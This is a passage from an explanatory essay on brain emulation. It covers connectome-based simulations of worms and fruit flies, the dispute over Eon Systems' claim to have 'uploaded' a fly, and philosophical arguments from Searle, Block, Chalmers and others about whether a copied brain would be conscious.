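But they would lose the main reason for copying a mechanism, which is that a faithful copy should behave correctly even in situations nobody has tested. A laboratory mouse that has never met a snake may still have circuits that would make it freeze if it did. A copy of its brain would include those circuits. A network trained on videos of its life would have no examples of the reaction to learn from, so its response to a snake would be a guess. The list program had a similar limitation, since it matched the adding machine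 only until its list was full.

*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a way to check for this kind of failure. The researchers simulated two circuits of 500 neurons, one in which signals flowed forwards and one with loops. They trained artificial networks on 1,000 trials of each circuit's activity and kept another 1,000 for testing. They then disturbed the circuits and checked whether the networks could predict the effects. The networks without biological constraints began with every neuron connected to every other, so their starting connections didn't show which circuit had loops. Adding biological constraints helped networks predict activity in conditions they hadn't been trained on.

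Lo-fi uploading could therefore be closer to or further from emulation. If a network had a mouse's actual wiring, matched the mouse's recorded activity and responded correctly to optogenetic experiments, it would be close to an emulation, however its makers had found the settings. A network trained only on video would be a designed AI that imitates a mouse.

Lo-fi uploading also needs a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a purely data-driven model of *C. elegans* can predict brain activity for about 20 time steps using recordings from the 284 worms available, and would need about 8,400 worms to predict 180. Researchers can pool data from thousands of worms because the animals are so alike, but pooling data from many people would not copy one person's memories. Schons expects that even the first detailed emulations will be generic, because they will combine data from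 many individuals.

### How much understanding each approach needs

Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation project to need rather little understanding of how the brain functions. That seems plausible for an animal in which researchers can record and stimulate nearly every neuron. They could find most faults by comparing the model with the animal, and would need to know the circuits' functions mainly to choose which situations to test.

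Expecting to copy a human brain without working out how it works looks optimistic. A team with a wiring diagram and very few recordings would often have no data to check a model neuron against, so it would have to rely on knowing what the circuit was supposed to do. That knowledge can partly make up for missing data, so the team would need more of it for the brains that are hardest to record. Byrnes is probably right about human brains while recordings remain this scarce, but his argument depends on the limits of current instruments. A way to record a whole human brain would remove much of the need to understand it.

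Lo-fi uploading requires the least knowledge of the brain, but its makers have to decide which behaviour to record and how closely the network must match it. Reverse-engineering requires the most because it aims to explain each kind of circuit, but not even this approach requires defining intelligence.

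## What have the worm and fly models shown?

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for only a few small animals, so those animals are the best test so far of whether a copied nervous system behaves like the original. The models show that researchers can predict a surprising amount of what a fly does from its wiring alone, but also that a simulated animal can look convincing even when its copied brain contributes very little to its behavior.

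### A worm with 302 neurons

In 1986 the roundworm *C. elegans* became the first animal with a fully mapped connectome, according to the Simons Foundation (2022). It has only 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody has emulated it.

Researchers have made some correct predictions from the worm's wiring. Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers discover fundamental rules for how the brain controls movement* describes a theory that predicts which of the worm's neurons control particular movements. Colleagues in Cambridge killed individual neurons with a laser, and the effects on movement matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the wiring matters, but the researchers made these predictions without simulating a worm.

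A simulation also needs to capture how strongly each neuron affects the others. Researchers can now measure this by switching on one neuron with light and watching how the rest respond. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that signals in the living worm don't spread as expected from its anatomy. Most worm neurons also don't fire spikes, so the simple spiking neurons that modellers use for flies represent them poorly.

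Modellers have built many partial simulations of the worm, and an open project is trying to simulate the whole animal. A scientist who reviewed *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 study that used the worm's wiring for a different purpose, called the results of these simulation efforts "largely unsatisfying". Having a small brain to model and a complete wiring diagram has evidently not been enough to produce a satisfying simulation.

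### A fly brain made of identical neurons

A much cruder approach has worked better in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain. The model neurons differ only in which neurons they connect to, how many synapses each connection has, and whether they excite or inhibit their targets.

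Each neuron accumulates input and fires when its voltage gets high enough. Its voltage v and its recent input g follow two equations, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts:

20 × dv/dt = −52 − v + g  and  5 × dg/dt = −g

Without input, v stays at −52. Input pushes it up, but g fades within a few milliseconds and v leaks back towards −52. If v passes −45, the neuron fires a spike and v returns to −52. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each neuron it reaches by

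s × n × 0.275

where n is the number of synapses in the connection, and s is +1 if the neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. In a neuron at rest, input through one synapse raises v by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A single spike therefore has to arrive through roughly 160 synapses to make the neuron fire. Otherwise, several spikes have to arrive close together.

The researchers adjusted only one number, 0.275, which is the same for every synapse in the brain. They found it by trial and error, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). Minnick and colleagues explain that the researchers chose a value at which activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons makes a motor neuron called MN9 fire. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, which the fly extends to feed. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, and predictions the researchers hadn't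 tuned it to make are better evidence.

In the most useful test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model and recorded whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in living flies and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted in living flies | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that MN9 would fire | 10 types | 1 type |
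| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. Its positive predictions are more impressive. Of the 11 it made, 10 were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that worked in living flies.

The model matched real flies in several other ways. Bitter tastes suppressed its response to sugar. It predicted that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood class of taste neurons, would discourage feeding but wouldn't stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed this. In a separate part of the brain, stimulating touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated a small group of neurons that earlier experiments had linked to antennal grooming.

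Some of the model's failures also point to what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and the model's neurons are silent until an experimenter activates something, so inhibiting them changes nothing. In the model, another cell type, Usnea, also plays no role in feeding. But when the researchers blocked a gene that cells need to process neuropeptides, living flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced. Its role probably depends on these chemical signals, which the model doesn't include.

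Shiu and colleagues copied the connections of one fly but tested the model on other flies, so their results are evidence about flies in general and can't show that the model shares anything peculiar to the fly they copied. They relied on earlier research to identify the neurons that detect sugar and the one that lifts the proboscis, but they didn't need to know how the thousands of neurons in between worked.

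### Training the visual system

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to fill in some of what a connectome leaves out. Their model covers 64 cell types in the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 unknown settings, because cells of the same type share settings. These include how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is between one type and another.

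The researchers had no recordings to fit these settings to, so they trained the network to estimate how things were moving in video clips, reasoning that the real circuit does something similar. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ones with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

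The network needed both the connectome and the training to predict activity well. With the real wiring but random settings, it still predicted the responses to brightness but did badly on the direction of motion. A trained network with only a rough map of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Even with both the connectome and training, different versions of the network could reach different solutions. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that two groups of the trained versions differed in which direction of motion one type of T4 cell prefers, although their average task errors were almost identical, at 5.297 and 5.316.

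This result supports the use of connectomes, but it less clearly supports the idea that engineers can copy a brain without knowing what its circuits are for. The researchers used their knowledge that this circuit detects motion to make up for missing measurements. They also assembled the wiring from several partial maps and repeated one standard pattern across the eye, rather than copying an individual fly's visual system.

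### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," wrote its chief executive, Andregg (2026).

The company had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. Two days after Andregg's post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the two work together:

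1. Something happens in the virtual world, and software activates the matching sensory neurons. If a leg touches sugar, it activates taste neurons, and if dust builds up, it activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, which has about 140,000 neurons, runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. Software reads the activity of a few output neurons that the engineers picked by hand. Two pairs called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, another group controls grooming, and MN9 controls feeding.
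4. Controllers in the body model convert these signals into movements of the joints for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model can send commands such as "go forward" or "turn left" while the controllers coordinate the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this coordination. Eon's model includes none of them. A connectome of a fly's brain and nerve cord suggests that these neurons matter a great deal, because control of walking and flight is spread across many local circuits, according to Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*.

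Eon was open about most of this. Andregg said that the company couldn't trace the real motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the virtual fly couldn't form long-term memories. In its technical account, Eon calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative", since it has little influence on what the fly does. Eon also says that hunger, hormones and learning, among other things, are largely missing, and warns against treating the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

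Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without saying how it was measured. The figure may come from the earlier tests of the brain model alone, in which 10 of 11 predictions (91%) were correct. If so, it doesn't measure the behavior of the fly in the video.

Critics objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that Eon could have replaced the connectome with a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would have looked much the same, because the body model could already do all three. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such a body can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning badly timed signals into tidy steps. Carboncopies promotes research on brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to play down a real success.

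Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is a fair reason to leave out the details of the legs, but it means the video can show only how well the brain model directs the body, and there were few decisions to make in the virtual world.

The script objection applies to the video, not to Shiu and colleagues' experiments, which show that the wiring predicts parts of feeding and grooming. Connecting that model to a body was useful engineering, but the video adds little evidence that the copied brain works. Outsiders also had trouble checking the system because Eon didn't release its code. The blog post *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* reports rebuilding part of it from the company's description in about three days.

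Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, makes a more modest claim than Andregg. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he says the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defends his claim by saying there are different levels of uploading. If so, Shiu and colleagues had already partly uploaded a fly in 2024, and so had anyone else who built a model from a connectome.

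### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026). The team created a deliberately absurd animal by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body, then trained it to walk.

The fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how these are changing. The researchers connected them at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron normally senses. Signals passed through the worm's connectome, where the strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

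Only this last network learned anything, and the connections inside the worm's brain never changed. Brunton and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the joints moved like those of real walking flies.

The result walked very realistically, with natural joint movements and well-coordinated legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is scientifically meaningless, and that realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee a realistic brain. They also say it isn't an emulation, because its parts no longer do what they do in a worm.

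They also suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, since all the learning happened elsewhere, but they didn't test this. The journal eLife published the unrevised study with three reviews on 17 August 2026, and the missing test was one of the main complaints. One reviewer asked them to shuffle the worm's connectome, replace it with a random network or try some other simple system.

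The missing test matters more for the claim about random networks than for the main conclusion, because the fly walked even with a worm's connectome, which is the wrong wiring for a fly. The study can't show whether the worm's connectome contributed anything to the walking.

Two reviewers thought the worm's wiring might have helped. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, so their wiring may be good at producing rhythms, which the trained network could have used to move the legs. Brunton and colleagues think the worm's neurons were active in cycles because the moving legs kept sending them cyclical signals. Repeating the experiment with shuffled wiring would help settle this.

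One of the same two reviewers also raised a harder question. Brunton and colleagues knew their model was meaningless because they had built it that way. If they had instead used a fly's brain and connected all the sensors correctly, could they have told from the results whether the model was meaningful?

The study doesn't directly test Eon's fly, which used fly wiring. Eon's engineers also hand-picked output neurons that do similar jobs in real flies. But Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual-system model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. If he is right, walking can't be used to test whether a fly's brain has been copied successfully.

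### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Researchers can better test a model by running it with both the real wiring and shuffled wiring. If both versions do something equally well, that behaviour isn't evidence that the copied connections matter.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 nerve cord neurons that control a fly's legs. They activated two neurons that make a living fly walk and recorded the signals to the muscles. They did not train the networks, but for each one they tried the same 132 combinations of three overall settings and chose the best.

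Rewired networks produced rhythm easily but coordinated opposing muscles much less well than the real wiring did. In one fly's connectome, 19 of 40 rewired networks reached a stronger rhythm than the real wiring. To bend a joint properly, an animal has to relax one muscle while it tightens the opposing one. Guan and colleagues scored this coordination from −1, if opposing muscles always received the same signal, to 1, if one signal always rose as the other fell. The real wiring scored 0.31, and none of the rewired networks scored more than 0.15. In a second fly's connectome, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best rewired network 0.08.

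The likely cause is that, in the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle tend to inhibit its opponent, usually through a neuron in between. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing muscles, coordination disappeared but the rhythm remained. When they swapped inputs within the same muscle group, most of the coordination survived. A modeller who checked only for rhythm would have missed coordination, the most important thing the wiring produces. Likewise, a rhythm in the digital sphinx's worm neurons would be weak evidence of anything.

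Minnick and colleagues simulated a fly's whole nervous system, using 172,433 neurons from a connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord. They used Shiu and colleagues' published settings without retuning and put the simulation in the NeuroMechFly body. Twenty simulated flies then searched for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls in the way.

| Version | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
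|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

These differences are large, but much of the flies' navigation came from a hand-written rule that set which way to turn by comparing the smell on the fly's left and right. The brain model supplied a number, called the valence, for how attractive the smell was. In a simpler arena with three sources, the researchers fixed the valence at a suitable value instead of using the brain model's output. The flies without a mushroom body then found all three sources, and the rewired flies found 2.55 on average. In this task, at least, a constant could replace most of what the real wiring contributed.

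The model's performance without a body is better evidence about the wiring. Before running it, Minnick and colleagues wrote down what should happen in 15 pathways whose function they already knew. Seven behaved as predicted, including the responses to sugar and to looming objects. A pathway usually did so if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input.

The failures show what a connectome leaves out. In simulation, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron, because in a living fly the two are also joined by an electrical connection that isn't in the wiring data. Adding that connection by hand fixed the problem. Smells also activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, a figure they couldn't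 have chosen without knowing what normal activity looked like.

Comparisons with shuffled wiring can be unfair. Modellers often adjust the unknown settings until the real wiring works, then use the same settings for the shuffled version, which might have worked better with different ones. Liu compares several ways of doing this. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model using the real connection strengths, then tested it with those strengths shuffled. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. Minnick and colleagues also gave their rewired network settings that they hadn't chosen for it.

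Liu shows that the choice of settings can reverse a result. In a model of how flies learn about smells, the real connections from the mushroom body's main cells scored 0.09 higher than a shuffled version on a measure of memory accuracy. They did so whether Liu tuned the settings on the real wiring or separately for each version. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower than the shuffled version.

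The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype, and a connectome doesn't record that share. At about 44%, the share that brain imaging suggests, the model with real wiring couldn't learn the task at all. Real flies do learn about smells, so the problem must be in the model.

Other findings held under all of Liu's methods. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate, as the fly's wiring does, helped the model learn, and the fly's real compass wiring helped it learn to track which way the fly was facing. But *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), which used a different compass model with trained settings, reports no established advantage for the real wiring over rewired networks that kept each neuron's number of connections.

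Results also depend on how researchers shuffle the wiring and what settings the networks start from. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), randomised wiring did better than a compressed fly connectome, but only because the links between sensory and motor neurons had been randomised too. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that a network with real visual wiring seemed to learn faster than a shuffled one only because both started from settings trained on the real wiring. The advantage vanished when both started from the same random settings, though Dhiman trained them for only five or ten steps.

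Across these studies, the exact wiring seems to matter most for sending particular signals to particular places. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the fly larva, rough statistics of the wiring determine the brain's overall response, but the exact connections determine where inputs go. This partly answers the reviewer's question. Modellers should look for something the real wiring does that fair alternative wirings can't, and then check that a living fly does it too.

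### The fly that played Doom

On 3 September 2026, the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and other groups released a connectome of an adult male fly's entire central nervous system, according to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026). Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) reports that it covers about 166,700 neurons in the brain, visual system and nerve cord. It therefore includes the leg-control neurons missing from Eon's model. Guan and colleagues used this connectome for one of their two simulations.

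The public mostly saw it play video games. Within two days, graduate student Evan Sinclair Smith had connected it to *Minecraft*. Other people soon had it playing *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In the *Doom* version, according to Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and software converts the resulting brain activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program activates two dopamine neurons as a punishment, in the hope that the fly will learn. In the *Super Mario* version, Mario jumps around and repeatedly walks into walls.

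Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked at the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most didn't include a complete loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single song and couldn't play others, so it wasn't making much use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, and Mineault thinks this makes the connectome "beside the point". The digital sphinx was meant to expose this problem.

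Some hobbyists have been more careful. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that takes input from a webcam and drives a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine report its movements to the simulated fly's sense of balance. The *Doom* and *Super Mario* versions lack this feedback, so this setup is more like an animal. But its maker would still have to run the simulation with its connections shuffled to show that the fly's own wiring was responsible for the machine's movements.

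Video games are also a poor test of a copied fly. Nobody knows how a real fly would play *Doom*, so a high score wouldn't show that the model is an accurate copy.

Carboncopies therefore proposes judging an emulation by how closely its internal activity matches the animal's, even when the animal isn't doing a task. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says an uploaded fly should also respond to new situations as the original would have. These standards don't require a definition of intelligence, but someone still has to decide which kinds of activity and behaviour must match, and how closely. Eon is drafting its own framework for describing how faithful an emulation is.

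The hardest standard to meet would be for a model to behave like one particular fly. None of these experiments attempted that, although flies can learn and therefore differ in what they remember. Researchers could train a fly to avoid a certain smell, scan its brain and test whether a model built from the scan avoided the smell too. They would also have to scan and model an untrained fly, because if both models avoided the smell, the test would not show that the first had reproduced a memory.

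## Would copying the brain's organisation also copy consciousness?

If a model of a trained fly avoided the same smell as the fly, that would be good evidence that the model had kept a memory, but it wouldn't show that the smell felt like anything to the model.

Suppose engineers built a computer emulation that reproduced every relevant cause and effect in a human brain. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for nearly fifty years. They mostly agree about how the copy would behave, but disagree about which properties of a brain make it conscious, and so about what the engineers would have to preserve.

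### A speaker made of water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rules to match the symbols by their shapes and work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the same program would do, he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

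One of the objections he considers, the "brain simulator reply", in effect proposes brain emulation. Its supporters would replace the rulebook with a program that simulates the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as the speaker reads the story and answers the questions. If the speaker understands Chinese, they say, the program must too, because the two do not differ at the level of the synapses.

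Searle answers by having the man in the room operate a set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the resulting flow of water produces an answer in Chinese. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand it. In Searle's view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of neural firing but not the brain's causal powers, meaning its ability to produce a mind.

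He also finds it odd that anyone in AI would make this reply, because he thought the whole idea of AI was to explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. Supporters of emulation aim instead to reproduce the mind without explaining it.

Searle says that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that Martians might think with different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might be able to carry out photosynthesis. But he doesn't say which physical features of the brain matter, so engineers who accepted his argument would know that a program wasn't enough but not what else was needed.

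Functionalists usually answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle replies that the man could memorise the whole arrangement of pipes and do all the firings in his imagination. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle argues that he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This assumes that a man must understand whatever something inside him understands. If anyone could work through the activity of 86 billion neurons in his head, he might contain two minds, and we would learn nothing about one by questioning the other in English. Searle objects that the Chinese part of the man would know only which squiggle follows which. That is true of the man applying the rules, but the dispute is about whether it is also true of the speaker he is simulating. Searle's stronger objection is that his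 critics haven't shown that the whole system does understand.

### A nation in place of a brain

Searle's example is mainly about understanding. Two years earlier, Block used a similar example in *Troubles with Functionalism* to raise doubts about experience. He first targeted functionalists who describe a mind by a table of rules.

Block imagines that the government of China adopts functionalism and asks a billion citizens to run a human mind for an hour. Radios connect them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display a letter that stands for the system's current state. Each citizen carries out one entry in the table. One of them, for example, might wait until the letter is G and a particular signal arrives from the body, then send a particular output and change the letter to M. Most citizens might do nothing all hour, but they have to be ready because the table also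 covers what the person would have done in other circumstances.

If the table described you, the nation and its artificial body would behave as you would. Block doubts that the two together would have any experiences. This is called the absent qualia argument, because "qualia" is philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people are far too few. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they put the minimum at 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, a crowd too large to comprehend, so nobody should trust their intuitions about it. A table needs so many people because each person covers only one state of the machine. Thirty on-off switches have about a billion possible combinations, so a billion people could cover every state of a machine with only thirty switches.

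This is a good objection to Block's version, but it depends on giving each person an entry in the table. If each person instead did the job of one neuron, the nation would need only about 86 billion people and would be much closer to an emulation.

Chalmers (1995) gives a simpler reply in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*: it seems just as strange that a mass of neurons should produce consciousness, yet it does. Strangeness is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is conscious. Block had anticipated this reply. He says we know brains can be conscious because we have them, but we have no such knowledge about nations. He adds that if the nation's body screamed, the best explanation would be that somebody had designed the system to scream when you would, not that it was in pain.

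Block's last point applies well to the lo-fi mouse, whose makers would train a network until it squeaked at the right moments. It applies less well to a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, because the engineers wouldn't have designed any of its screams. The screams would come from a copied mechanism that, in the original brain, produced screams when the person was in pain.

Block thinks that something made of unusual ingredients can still have experiences. In another of his examples, tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons, and a visitor to their part of the universe gradually comes to be made of this matter. Block thinks the visitor would feel pain as before, because the electrochemical workings of the synapses wouldn't have changed. The nation has nothing like our neurophysiology. An emulation falls between these cases, since it would follow the same steps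 as our neurons without using their chemistry.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers wanted to do better than trade intuitions. He defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, in fine enough detail, will have exactly the same kind of experience. To specify a functional organisation, someone has to list:

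- a number of parts, without saying what they are made of
- the possible states of each part
- the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and on the current states of all the parts, and by which the parts produce the system's outputs.

"Fine enough" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain. His claim is about the laws of nature in our world. He accepts that we can imagine a copy without experience, much as we can imagine a world without relativity.

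His first argument, about "fading qualia", assumes that the principle is false and tries to show that this leads somewhere implausible.

1. Suppose a robot with a silicon brain has the same functional organisation as Chalmers but no experiences.
2. Surgeons replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. They then replace a second neuron, a third, and so on until none are left. The organisation stays the same throughout, so his behaviour does too.
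3. Chalmers is conscious at the start, and by assumption the system at the end isn't. His experience must therefore either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience. That would be a discontinuity unlike any in the known laws of nature.
5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, with only faint experiences. At a basketball game Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms and the deafening crowd, but he sees pale pink and hears a distant rumble.
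6. Joe is conscious and thinks as rationally as Chalmers does, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, and concludes that the robot was probably conscious after all.

Searle gives a different account of the halfway stage, in which a patient might realise with horror that he was going blind and try to say so, but hear himself calmly say that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this new belief, because it would have to change what his remaining neurons do, and they are doing just what they did before.

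The fading argument doesn't rule out that a silicon copy might have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red. Chalmers's second argument, about "dancing qualia", is meant to do so. If surgeons replaced the brain in ten equal stages, at least one stage would have to change the experience noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes couldn't turn red into blue. The surgeons build a silicon duplicate of that stage's circuit and install it beside the original, with a switch between them. When they flip the switch, the patient's experience of an apple changes from red to blue, and when they flip it back, the experience returns to red. The patient is paying full attention but notices nothing, because both circuits send identical signals to the rest of the brain.

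Chalmers admits that his argument doesn't exclude very slight differences in colour, or changes at the edge of vision where the patient isn't paying attention. It also doesn't apply directly to a copy that runs at a different speed from the brain, because a slow circuit wouldn't fit into a fast one. That could matter for emulations, which may run slowly at first, although Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change what something looks like.

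### Could Joe be wrong about everything?

Both arguments depend on the premise that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in their own experience. This is usually true. But the thought experiments involve a kind of change that nobody has undergone, and their setup guarantees that the person's judgements will stay the same.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before. Similarly, if a thermometer's needle is stuck, an unchanged reading doesn't show that the temperature has stayed the same.

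Chalmers suggests that surgeons could in principle perform the switching experiment, and predicts that the patient would report a constant red. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But someone who believed the patient's experience was flickering between red and blue would predict the same report, so the report couldn't support one view over the other.

Some patients are badly wrong about their experience, such as people with Anton syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says they aren't a good comparison, because something has gone wrong with how they form beliefs, whereas Joe's thinking works as well as anyone's. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Block's reply that something has gone wrong with Joe too, since his introspection misfires completely. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only because Joe's functional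 organisation is normal, but the original question was whether normal organisation is enough for normal experience.

Mogensen then offers an alternative in which nobody is mistaken. Suppose people replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of someone else or a fainter bronze of Aristotle. Mogensen suggests that an experience might similarly be a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. At some point there would be no fact about whether Joe was still having his original experience, and eventually he would have no experience, but he would never see pale pink.

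This reply depends on the controversial assumptions that consciousness can have borderline cases and that holism is true. Holism is the view that parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to the whole. If holism is false, surgeons could replace just the neurons that handle vision, and it seems the patient would still hear the crowd but would have no visual experience and wouldn't notice.

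Chalmers accepts holism, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to that part. Others reject holism because they think a small region at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. But the person might never be able to report activity confined to that region, which would be another reason to doubt that people always notice their own experiences.

Mogensen also thinks it less strange than Chalmers does that vivid experience might suddenly vanish. If someone keeps writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" with a lighter and lighter touch, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left.

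Chalmers's arguments still show that anyone who thinks silicon can't be conscious must accept a surprising claim about brains that are part neurons and part silicon. But the objections show that there are several such claims to choose from, and some of them aren't very hard to accept. Chalmers called his own case a plausibility argument rather than a proof. In the 1990s he thought dancing qualia was the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers fading qualia.

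### What Mandelbaum says engineers would lose

If no thought experiment can settle which properties matter, engineers might look to scientific theories of consciousness. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* compares what three such theories imply for emulation.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the person has another thought about it. Global workspace theory instead requires the state to be widely shared among the brain's systems. Both theories depend on what a state does, so under either theory a copy with the right organisation would be conscious whatever its hardware.

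The third, which Block favours, is the biological theory that consciousness depends on the particular machinery of our brains, including the way they convert signals between electrical and chemical form. On this theory, a computer that merely calculated the results of those conversions wouldn't be conscious.

Part of Block's case for the biological theory comes from an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicates which row to report, they can name three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can name only three or four letters in total. Block infers that people consciously see nearly all the letters but can report only a few. If so, being available for report can't be what makes a state conscious.

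That would be a problem for global workspace theory, and perhaps for higher-order theories, but it would be weak evidence for the biological theory. The extra letters might be conscious because of some other functional arrangement, such as a loop of activity within the visual system, and a computer might be able to reproduce that too. Block also argues that the biological theory fits our inability to see how any brain state could be an experience. Mandelbaum finds this unconvincing too, because nobody can see how a biological state could be an experience.

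Mandelbaum nevertheless thinks the biological theory is a real possibility. He also thinks neuromodulators are a problem even for functionalists, because a drug can calm or excite someone, probably without altering the connectome. Functionalists can accept this if they become what Mandelbaum calls "subneural functionalists", who hold that the organisation that matters is at a smaller scale than the neuron, perhaps far smaller.

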